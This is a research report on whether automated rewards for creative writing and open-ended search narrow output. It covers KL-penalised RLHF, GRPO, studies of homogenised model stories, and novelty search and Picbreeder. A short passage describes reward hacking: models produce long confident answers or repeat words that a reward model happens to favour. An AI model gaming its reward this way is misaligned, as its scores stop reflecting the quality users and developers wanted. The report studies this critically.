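# Reward design for open-ended creativity: can automated reward signals support creative exploration without narrowing it?

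## Rewards, creativity and what counts as narrowing

Reward design means choosing the score that an AI system is trained to increase. For some tasks, such as writing a proof or playing a game, a program can check the result and use that check as the score, which is called a verifiable reward. Open-ended tasks, such as writing a story or searching for a new kind of design, have many good answers and no fixed test of success. Developers want automatic scores for these tasks too, because human judgements are slow and costly. The worry is that such a score can improve individual works while making them more alike. Researchers disagree about whether this is avoidable.

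### How a reward changes a model

Take a language model that many people ask for the same thing, a short story about a lost key. The answers differ, because there is some chance in the choice of each word. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, defines the policy, which is the model in training, as a probability distribution over possible outputs. Suppose that at the start 40% of the stories are family tales in which the key opens a grandmother's house, 30% are comedies, 20% are ghost stories and 10% consist of letters. (All the numbers about the lost key are inventions, small enough to check by hand.)

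A reward signal is a number assigned to an output. For stories, it usually comes from another model. Developers can collect preference data, which records which of two stories a rater preferred, and train a reward model on it until the preferred story tends to get the higher number. They can also prompt a language model to score stories, which makes it an LLM judge. Lambert reproduces one such prompt, from a chatbot test called MT-Bench, that lists creativity among the qualities to weigh, alongside helpfulness and accuracy, but doesn't define it. The model being trained can also judge itself. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek used its model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions, where hard-coding a check was impractical.

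Training against such a score with no restraint can turn a fluent model into one that produces nonsense. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, the reference model, and charge the policy for its distance from that copy. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

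Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, $r(y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and $\beta$ is a number the developer picks. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty.

Say that family tales earn 8 on average, comedies 5, ghost stories 4 and stories in letters 3, and that training moves the mix from 40-30-20-10 to 85-10-4-1. The average reward climbs from 5.8 to about 7.5. The divergence between the two mixes, counting each kind of story as a single output and using natural logarithms, is about 0.44. With $\beta$ at 1 the move gains 1.7 and costs 0.44, so it pays. With $\beta$ at 5 it costs 2.2 and does not, although a smaller shift towards family tales still would. (The objective has an exact solution, which one school of thought blames for narrowing.)

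As Lambert points out, the penalty is large where the policy puts a lot of probability on outputs that the reference model hardly ever produces. The penalty for dropping a kind of story is much smaller. If the policy stopped writing stories in letters and shared their 10% among the other kinds in proportion, the divergence would be only 0.11. If it instead gave 10% to a kind of story that the reference model writes once in 100,000 tries, the divergence would be about 0.83. So a penalty that protects a model's fluency also discourages new kinds of story.

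A common method for turning scores into training is GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in work on mathematics. The policy writes several stories for one prompt, and each story gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of stories in the group. Training then makes stories with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. Suppose the policy writes four: two family tales that score 9 and 7, a comedy that scores 5 and a story in letters that scores 3. The mean is 6. The standard deviation is 2.24, if one divides the squared deviations by four, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Dividing by three instead shrinks them to ±1.16 and ±0.39; *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

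The formula uses only the scores, so training favours the second family tale even if it repeats the first almost line for line, and discourages the story in letters although it is the only one of its kind. Because the formula also divides by the standard deviation, scores of 6.3, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.7 would have produced exactly the same advantages. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts on which the scores barely differ, and one variant of GRPO leaves out the division for that reason. The bias seems especially awkward for stories, since a gap of a fifth of a point between two decent stories may be only noise in the reward model.

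Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what its designers wanted it to measure. Lambert, who calls it over-optimisation, gives the examples of long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and of rare words repeated because a quirk of the reward model favours them. He also describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other.

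Reward hacking and narrowing are different faults, though they often occur together. If a reward model happens to give higher scores to stories that end with a lesson, and soon every story about the lost key ends with one, the policy has both hacked the reward and narrowed. But if readers really do like the family tales best, a policy that writes only family tales has narrowed without hacking the reward.

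### What makes a work creative

Psychologists mostly use a two-part definition of creativity, which Kim and Runco give as originality and effectiveness in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*. The second part excludes things that are new but worthless, such as a meaningless string of letters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense".

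In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2004) defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes three kinds of surprise. An idea may be merely unlikely, as when a cartoonist draws a politician as a newt. It may fit a familiar style in a way nobody had realised was possible. Or it may have seemed impossible until someone changed the rules of the style, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in its home key.

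These definitions seem to capture much of what readers mean by "creativity". In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people rate 200 short stories, half by human writers and half by language models. Ratings for creativity correlated most strongly with those for novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity. All of these except authenticity come more or less directly from the two definitions.

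Boden calls an idea psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if nobody has had it before. Anything historically new must also be psychologically new. In Boden's example of purely psychological newness, a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The distinction fits a language model a little awkwardly, because the model's training text may well include *Macbeth*. It still determines whether a reward for newness should compare a story with the system's own earlier stories or with everything that people have published.

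Value is the harder part of the definition of creativity. Some philosophers would drop it, arguing that a new method of torture can be creative but have no value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. This matters for scoring because a story told in letters could be excellent of its kind and still lose to a decent family tale every time a rater compares the two.

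In *Creativity and the Evolution of Culture*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi (1997) argues that people produce variations and a "field" of gatekeepers selects among them, much as an environment selects among mutations. The field therefore decides what is good, rather than the maker or anything in the work itself. He repeats an estimate that the field of modern art in the United States was some 10,000 people in Manhattan. In his account, Van Gogh's canvases *became* creative only when later artists, critics and collectors read them by new standards, and science cannot answer whether they had been creative all along.

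One can use this idea without going that far, and researchers on reward models have adopted it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, call a domain creative when a field of people, rather than a compiler or a proof checker, judges its products. By that test even software and mathematics qualify, since people decide which code to accept and which papers get prizes. In this report, creative value similarly means the worth of a new work as judged by people competent in its field.

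The standard that an automatic score has to match can therefore change over time. A reward model fitted to the verdicts of Van Gogh's contemporaries would have given his paintings low scores, and on Csikszentmihalyi's account those scores would have been correct at the time. According to Boden, people also find it hard to recognise their aesthetic values, harder to put them into words, and harder still to state them clearly enough for a program.

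### Exploration, diversity and novelty

A reward that increases one of exploration, diversity and novelty can reduce another, though people often use the three words interchangeably. Exploration means trying kinds of output whose value is not yet known, during training or search. Diversity is how much the finished outputs in a set differ from one another. Novelty is how much a single work differs from what came before.

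More exploration during training can leave a policy's finished stories less diverse. Suppose a developer doubles the number of kinds of story the policy tries, and one of the new kinds is a sentimental tale about a dog that digs up the key. If that tale scores highest, the policy might end up writing little else, and its stories would also be less novel if the tale is an old one. If the developer instead cuts training short, the policy explores less, but its stories stay more varied than after a full run because much of the original mix survives.

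Diversity and novelty can also move in opposite directions. If a hundred stories about a lost key are all told from inside the lock, in a form no one has used before, they are novel but very similar. Replacing them with retellings of a hundred different fairy tales increases diversity but reduces novelty. Novelty also doesn't require much exploration. A model might happen to produce the view from inside the lock during a short training run. In a much longer run, it might try that view, receive a low score, and settle on familiar stories about grandmothers.

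Diversity here means difference between stories, which is separate from variety within one story. More variety within a story is not obviously good. Tutone and colleagues measured how much the sentences in each story differed in meaning, and found that stories with more variation got slightly lower ratings for creativity, perhaps because readers found them disjointed.

### Where narrowing can happen

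Narrowing is a loss of diversity among good outputs or a reduction in the range a search can reach. Only good outputs count toward diversity here because a model that stops producing gibberish also loses some variety, and that loss is harmless.

The simplest case is narrowing within one model's answers. Two stories drawn at random from the original mix about the lost key have a 30% chance of being the same kind. After training has moved the mix to 85-10-4-1, the chance is 73%. Researchers call it mode collapse when nearly all the probability is on a few kinds of output. Experiments are needed to show how far real training goes in this direction.

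Variety across models can differ from variety within each model. Suppose four companies each release a model that writes only one kind of story, each a different kind. Every model has collapsed, yet a reader who asks all four gets the whole range. If all four models instead have the original mix, each looks varied on its own, but switching between them adds no variety. Measuring one model at a time would miss this difference, which matters a good deal if most writers end up consulting models that learned from similar rewards.

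The hardest loss to see is a reduction in what a search can ever reach. Boden describes a style of thinking as a "conceptual space", something like a road map. People have long since made every possible move in noughts and crosses, while nobody will ever exhaust the sonnet. But travelling every road on the map doesn't add a new one, and a system could produce endlessly varied stories without leaving the space where it began.

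Training can shrink that space, too. GRPO compares only the stories that the policy writes. A kind of story with a probability of one in a thousand appears in about 0.4% of groups of four, or about 0.04% if training has already cut its probability tenfold. A kind that never appears cannot receive a positive advantage of its own, however good it might have been. Search programs that keep an archive of earlier outputs as starting points run a similar risk when they discard whatever scores badly. They may discard a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to a later discovery without resembling it.

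Researchers have given four main answers to the question of whether automatic rewards can support creative exploration without narrowing it. Some argue that any fixed objective hinders discovery, because the steps towards something new often score badly against that objective. Others attribute the narrowing to the usual objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and think developers can change it to preserve variety among good outputs. A third group would reward novelty and learning directly. A fourth argues that people must still do the selecting, because no automatic score can replace human judgement of what is worth keeping.

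## How much current training narrows creative output

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four language models, using five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half had a lighthouse, and nearly half had a keeper. The names Elias, Mara and Elara appeared in 26.5%, 16.7% and 13.1%, and the remaining words were occupations such as clockmaker, baker and librarian. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

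These were small models available in April 2026 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI, though Hamilton and Mimno saw the same patterns in larger models from the same families. The character names vary by model. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in those of the Allen Institute's OLMo, while Claude hardly uses any of the three. Despite these differences, stories from all four are often set at a lighthouse.

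### Where the lighthouses come from

In pre-training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, mostly from the web. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preference data, and finally reinforcement learning, which trains the model against a reward. Hamilton and Mimno looked for their 11 words in each kind of text. "Elias" occurs 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 recent novels, 4 times in the fiction that OLMo 3 saw in pre-training, and 2,428 times in the generated stories.

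The Allen Institute also publishes OLMo's post-training data, in which only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in the example answers to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno therefore trace the words to preference data, which they think all current models have probably shared. They argue that a small dataset can have a disproportionate effect.

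That seems plausible, but the counts can't establish it, because Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain OLMo without those stories. In absolute numbers, most of the stories (2,092) are among the example answers. Where the data pair a preferred story with a rejected one, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred one. If the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, the pairs would not push the model towards lighthouses. They guess, but haven't tested, that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the harmless lighthouse keepers and clockmakers.

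The bare prompts also make it hard to compare the models with people. At most 1.4% of 272,600 stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for amateur fiction, contain one of the words, but the forum's users were answering many different, specific prompts. Hamilton and Mimno had no stories from people given only the prompt "Write a story", and those people might have clichés of their own.

### Comparing models with human writers

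Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had ten models write two stories for each of 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts. Each prompt also had two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words, posted within 15 minutes of each other, so neither writer was likely to have copied the other. The test is to decide which of two stories has a narrative more similar to that of a third, the reference story.

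Two people judged each of 100 such triplets and agreed on 86% of them. For the full set of 53,240, Thennal and Hatzel had GPT-5 break each story into themes, actions and outcomes. They then compared these using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with more similar meanings. The results matched the human judgements 82% of the time.

When one of the two candidate stories came from the same model as the reference story, it was closer to the reference 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When a person had written the reference, another person's story for the same prompt was closer to it than a model's only 30.8% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel suggest that the strongest models write something like an average story. Such a story can be fairly close to every human story even when the human stories are far apart.

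One could object that the human stories come from dozens of authors while each model counts as one. A novelist who answered the same prompt twice might repeat herself too. Comparisons between different models partly meet this objection. When one model had written the reference, the human judges chose another model's story over a person's 91% of the time, although in only 28 triplets. If each model is an author, these authors are much more alike than Reddit users are. (Some of the models were successive versions of one another, which would exaggerate the likeness a little.)

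Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had already reported on a larger scale that different models give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, collected 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a single model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

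For scale, Jiang and colleagues note that random pairs of answers score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs mostly answer different requests, so of course they differ. They looked instead at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These already have a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceed 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceed 0.8 two to three times as often. The effect is therefore smaller than it first looked, but it doesn't disappear. (Whether embeddings can measure diversity well enough is a separate dispute.)

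*Artificial Hivemind* also lacks a human comparison. In the data that Jiang and colleagues shared, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90% of the metaphors about time. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to check but left out the results because they suspected that chatbots had written most of the "human" answers.

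### Which part of training is responsible

Earlier comparisons suggested that post-training narrows output. According to *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback left outputs less diverse than supervised fine-tuning did. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, a conference paper on book reviews and code, also identified the alignment process as the probable cause. But alignment includes several stages, each with its own data and method, and much of the early work compared only a base model with a finished one, so it could not separate the effects of each stage.

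Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared three ways of post-training one OLMo base model. The Think version learned from example answers by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader mix of examples. Both then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero used only reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured diversity by how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

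| Version | Example answers | Preference data | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Training on broader examples restored a good part of the diversity that the two-teacher examples had removed, though preference training then took much of it away again. In the Think version, preference data caused only a small loss, but there was little diversity left to lose, so this doesn't show that such data are harmless.

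On story prompts, 16 answers from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different stories. For Think and Instruct, the figure was about 2.6, yet an LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. None of RL-Zero's rewards was for writing good stories, so its result shows only that a model can train on other rewards without losing the variety of its stories.

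It is also unclear how much of the drop from 6.9 to 2.6 counts as narrowing, since some of the lost stories may have been bad, and stories can't be checked for correctness. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the lost diversity was among correct answers. It was 83% in one test of instruction following and less than 10% in one coding test.

Li and colleagues had four versions of a larger OLMo model continue the openings of 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, along with some stories from less selective sources. The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. Variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after fine-tuning on examples, and to about half the human level after preference training. So a base model's variety is a poor proxy for human variety, and at least part of what fine-tuning removes is variation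 beyond the human level.

They also compared five continuations of the same story opening by the same model, which avoids comparing one model with many authors. Variation fell to 83% of the base model's level after fine-tuning, and to 37–43% after the later stages. The first drop is less certain than the second, because the base model was given only the opening, while the other versions were also told to continue it.

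Fine-tuning on examples doesn't always narrow a model. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a fine-tuned model's output can be more varied than the data it should match, depending on the model and the dataset. Preference training seems to be the more consistent cause of narrowing in creative writing, but these studies don't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. Li and colleagues say they can't identify the cause. A clean experiment would apply several training methods to the same preference data, then one method to several datasets, and compare the resulting stories. Karouzos and colleagues come closest, because they hold the base model fixed and vary the data, but their Think and Instruct versions already differ when preference training begins.

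### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the data would cause narrowing even with a perfect reward model, because raters favour familiar text. To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, in which both answers had the same rating for correctness. They measured familiarity by how probable a base model found each text, and then fitted

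$$P(A \text{ rated more helpful than } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(\ell_A-\ell_B)}}$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the words (strictly, of tokens, which are words or pieces of words). If raters didn't care about familiarity, $\alpha$ would be zero. Zhang and colleagues got 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This means that an answer one standard deviation more familiar than its rival would win about 59% of the time. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs.

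This is good evidence of a modest bias, which could matter because the usual training objective can amplify small preferences. But the main test matched answers only on correctness, so raters may have preferred familiar wording because it was clearer, which is a good reason to call an answer helpful. The raters also judged helpfulness rather than literary merit, and the judgements in one of the other datasets came from GPT-4 instead of people.

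Raters' bias toward the familiar also doesn't easily explain the name Elias. The name is rare in pre-training text, so a simple preference for what a base model finds probable should, if anything, favour more common names. A base model might still find Elias likely in a story with a lighthouse, but neither group of researchers tested that. For now, the bias seems to explain why stories become conventional better than it explains why they settle on this particular convention.

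### How much variety a prompt can recover

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose improbable words more often, has never worked very well for making stories more varied. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024), an early test with 100 stories at each of seven settings, found only a weak effect on how similar the stories were. Thennal and Hatzel found that temperature made a real difference to OLMo after fine-tuning on examples, but had little effect after preference training. In the fine-tuned model, the rate at which the model's own stories won the comparison fell from 99% to 77% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.

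*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) offers a likely reason. On prompts where a model should choose evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. The gap between options was sometimes over 14 on a logarithmic scale, or odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature halves the gap but still leaves odds of about 1,100 to one.

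Thennal and Hatzel also tried negative prompting. Their models took turns writing, and each prompt included all the earlier stories from the model's group and an instruction to write something as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to human ones.

Zhang and colleagues have had more success with a prompt they call Verbalized Sampling. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with its probability, and can ask for only improbable ones. In one example, the story had to begin "Without a goodbye". With an ordinary prompt, the model wrote three stories about a woman named Elara who had vanished from her partner's bed. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a departing friend, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

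Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 across poems, stories and jokes. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on poems by successive versions of Tulu 3, another model with public training stages. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training, while Verbalized Sampling kept it at around 30%.

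Some of Verbalized Sampling's gain in diversity probably comes from asking for several answers at once, which lets the model avoid repeating itself. When people rated the diversity of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for Verbalized Sampling, which also asks for the probability of each answer. The probabilities seem to help more with stories, where the averages were 2.74 for ordinary prompts, 2.76 for a plain list and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling does about as well as a request for all the answers in one list, or slightly worse.

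Rewording a request can also change the mix of answers without adding many new ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

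Even so, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that preference training leaves a good deal of variety in the model that ordinary prompts don't bring out. It is less clear whether this variety would match that of human writers, because Thennal and Hatzel did not test Verbalized Sampling in their comparison.

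## The view that fixed objectives work against discovery

Better preference data might correct raters' taste for familiar text, but since 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have argued that there is a deeper problem. A search that always moves towards its goal can miss the goal for that very reason, even if the score measures exactly what its designers wanted. They developed this argument using programs that evolve robot controllers and pictures, long before language models could write a passable story, so judging how much of it applies to language models takes some care.

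### An argument about stepping stones

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, begin by claiming that ambitious results depend on stepping stones, which often don't resemble what they lead to. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart tightens the tube, so the way out is to push them together first, which looks like getting more stuck.

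A program that scores each attempt by how far apart the fingers are will always reject pushing them together. More generally, a stepping stone that doesn't look like the goal gets a low score for closeness to it, and a search that keeps only high scorers discards it. If stepping stones don't resemble the goal, a more accurate measure of resemblance won't help, and it may do harm because the search will reject them more reliably.

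The claim is only that fixed objectives often work against discovery. Some goals can be reached by steady improvement, and for those a score for closeness to the goal works well. Lehman and Stanley expect more trouble with more ambitious goals, because people know less about the steps in between.

Lehman and Stanley call this difficulty deception, a term from research on evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of candidate solutions, make altered copies of the best, and repeat. An older definition of deception concerns how partial solutions combine. Under Lehman and Stanley's definition, a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, following the score, will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. This is rather loose, since the main way to discover that a problem is deceptive is to watch a search fail on it. But it implies that the score, not the algorithm,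 causes the failure, and researchers can test this by keeping the algorithm and changing the score.

### Searching for novelty

Novelty search, their alternative, scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already produced. The researcher first has to decide how to describe behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used only the place where the robot ends up. The program compares each new robot's end point with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots, and calculates

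$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest of those end points.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and dist is the ordinary distance (Lehman and Stanley used its square). A robot that stops in a familiar corner, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours, has a novelty of 2. A robot that ends up in an empty corridor might have a novelty of 12, even if the corridor leads away from the exit. The program adds a robot to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold, and the most novel robots become the parents of the next generation. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can end the search.

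Searching for novelty can work even though there are endless ways to be new. A great many different neural networks will steer a robot to the same end point, so there are far fewer distinct end points than networks. The underlying algorithm, NEAT, also starts from very small networks and gradually adds parts, so it tends to try simple behaviours first.

The test mazes had dead ends close to the exit. On the harder of two maps, NEAT solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs when it selected robots for closeness to the exit. Random selection did about as well, with 4 of 40. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, after an average of 35,109 evaluations out of the 250,000 allowed. On the easier map, both methods succeeded every time, but novelty search needed an average of 18,274 evaluations, while selection for closeness needed 56,334. Novelty search also produced smaller networks, with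 about 25 connections instead of 67.

Lehman and Stanley then tested a simulated two-legged robot, which had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when NEAT selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, and the best from selecting for distance walked 6.8 metres. More than 40% of the runs that selected for distance ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps. A robot that can't yet walk can score well on distance by falling a long way, while one that has just begun to swing its legs may fall sooner and score lower.

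These differences are large, and the algorithm and settings were the same, so they are good evidence that the score was at fault. But the score was crude. A designer who knew the maze could have scored the remaining distance along the corridors, and the search would no longer have been led into dead ends. Lehman and Stanley would reply that nobody has such a map for an ambitious goal. That is fair, but then the maze shows only that deception can happen and is little evidence of how common it is.

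### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, had no overall goal. Visitors used it to breed pictures (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked the ones they liked, and the program made 15 more by altering and combining those. Visitors could publish a picture whenever they were satisfied with it, and anyone else could then breed from it.

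A small neural network draws each picture. For each point, it takes the position and the distance from the centre and outputs a colour. The network combines simple functions such as sine waves, which produce repetition, and bell curves, which produce symmetry. NEAT again starts with a few of these functions and adds more over the generations.

By August 2010 the site had over 7,500 published pictures, including recognisable faces, animals and landscapes. Visitors had bred 88% of them from earlier pictures, either their own or other people's. The average session lasted about 20 generations, but the average published picture was the product of about 150.

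The ancestors often looked nothing like the pictures that descended from them. One of the site's best-known pictures, a skull, descended from a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), a study that replaced the site's users with AI models, traces a car back through a frog and an eye to a face.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same software could find such pictures on purpose. They used six pictures from the site as separate targets for NEAT. They replaced the visitor's choices with a resemblance score, which compared the brightness of the two pictures at each of 128 × 128 points and the change in brightness between neighbouring points. They ran NEAT 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of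 150 pictures each. The table compares the successful runs with how the pictures first came about.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations, targeted | Generations, Picbreeder | Connections, targeted | Connections, Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
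| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

On Picbreeder, visitors reached the skull in 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 in total. A single targeted run went through 4.5 million pictures without reaching it. Visitors found the warp in only five generations, and its network is smaller than the eye's, so the size of the original network doesn't fully explain which targets the targeted runs failed to reach.

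Woolley and Stanley compare the two ways the eye picture was evolved. The user who first bred it chose early pictures that looked nothing like an eye. The only targeted run that succeeded went through pictures that did resemble the target, and it took about 400 times as many generations. They conclude that resemblance to the target is the wrong guide for the search, and that a better measure of resemblance would have made the search worse.

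### Was it a fair test?

Woolley and Stanley chose as targets images that people had already bred. Nobody set out in 2007 to breed that particular skull, and anyone who had would probably have failed too. The 74 generations cover only the path that happened to lead to the skull, not the paths that led elsewhere.

A rough correction for this uses the total reported by Secretan and colleagues, about 140,000 generations for the first 7,000 or so published pictures. At 15 pictures per generation, that is 2.1 million pictures, still less than half the number in one targeted run, though it omits the sessions that visitors abandoned. The site got thousands of pictures that somebody thought worth publishing, but nobody had specified any of them in advance.

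Woolley and Stanley more or less accept this. They also report that visitors who wanted a particular picture often found the site frustrating. They say the achievement was the steady supply of interesting pictures, and that researchers should judge a search by its supply. This standard seems reasonable, but it changes the claim. The experiment shows that making a picture of a skull the target is a poor way to get one. It doesn't compare how many good pictures of any kind a search produces with and without targets.

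The resemblance score also penalized errors steeply. For a difference of $\Delta$ between two features, on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty was $1-e^{-5\Delta}$, so an error of half the scale received 92% of the maximum penalty. A good skull drawn slightly to one side might have scored badly. Woolley and Stanley answer that the score worked well enough when the search was easy. They gave NEAT the right network structure for the simplest target, with only five connection strengths left to adjust, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs.

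They also argue that the early pictures don't resemble the target, so no measure of resemblance could have rewarded them. That seems too strong. An early picture can share the skull's symmetry without matching it point by point, and a search that rewarded symmetry might have kept it. Woolley and Stanley didn't test such a search. Earle and colleagues also report that searches for known Picbreeder pictures do better when the program maintains a variety of good candidates.

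The experiment also replaced people with a program when it replaced free choice with a target, so the target may not explain the whole result. A person may notice that a blob looks promising, and Woolley and Stanley had no runs in which a program selected pictures without a target. Woolley (2012), in *Novelty-assisted Interactive Evolution Of Control Behaviors*, later had a person select robots in a maze while novelty search supplied new candidates. This combination found solutions faster than novelty search alone. Some of Picbreeder's success therefore probably came from having people choose, and not only from the lack of a target.

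### The same picture from a different network

Even when targeted runs succeeded in reproducing the crescent, their networks had about 26 connections, while the original had 7. Woolley and Stanley think this is because scoring pictures by resemblance rewards fixing one part at a time, and each fix needs its own piece of network. Visitors to Picbreeder tended to keep symmetrical pictures early on, so features that appeared later could be symmetrical without extra connections.

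Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, is much better than NEAT at hitting these targets. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used it to train a network to draw the skull, and the result is practically identical to the original. So some methods can reach the skull by aiming at it. Kumar and colleagues first had to convert the evolved network into a denser layout that suits gradient descent, then train it from random values. On the original, sparser layout, gradient descent failed in all three attempts.

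The two networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single connection can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two sides match only at the output, and changing any connection distorts the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because it uses separate machinery on each side for the same job, such as drawing an eye socket, and entangled because jobs that should be independent interfere with each other. The ideal is a unified, factored representation, in which each job has its own single mechanism.

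This could matter for creativity, since inventing a new skull means changing some features while keeping others. But Kumar and colleagues (who include Stanley and Lehman) present it as a hypothesis, and their detailed comparisons cover only three pictures. For language models, the evidence is indirect. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests it had no single way of adding. GPT-4 gets both right, though it might still use a different method for each.

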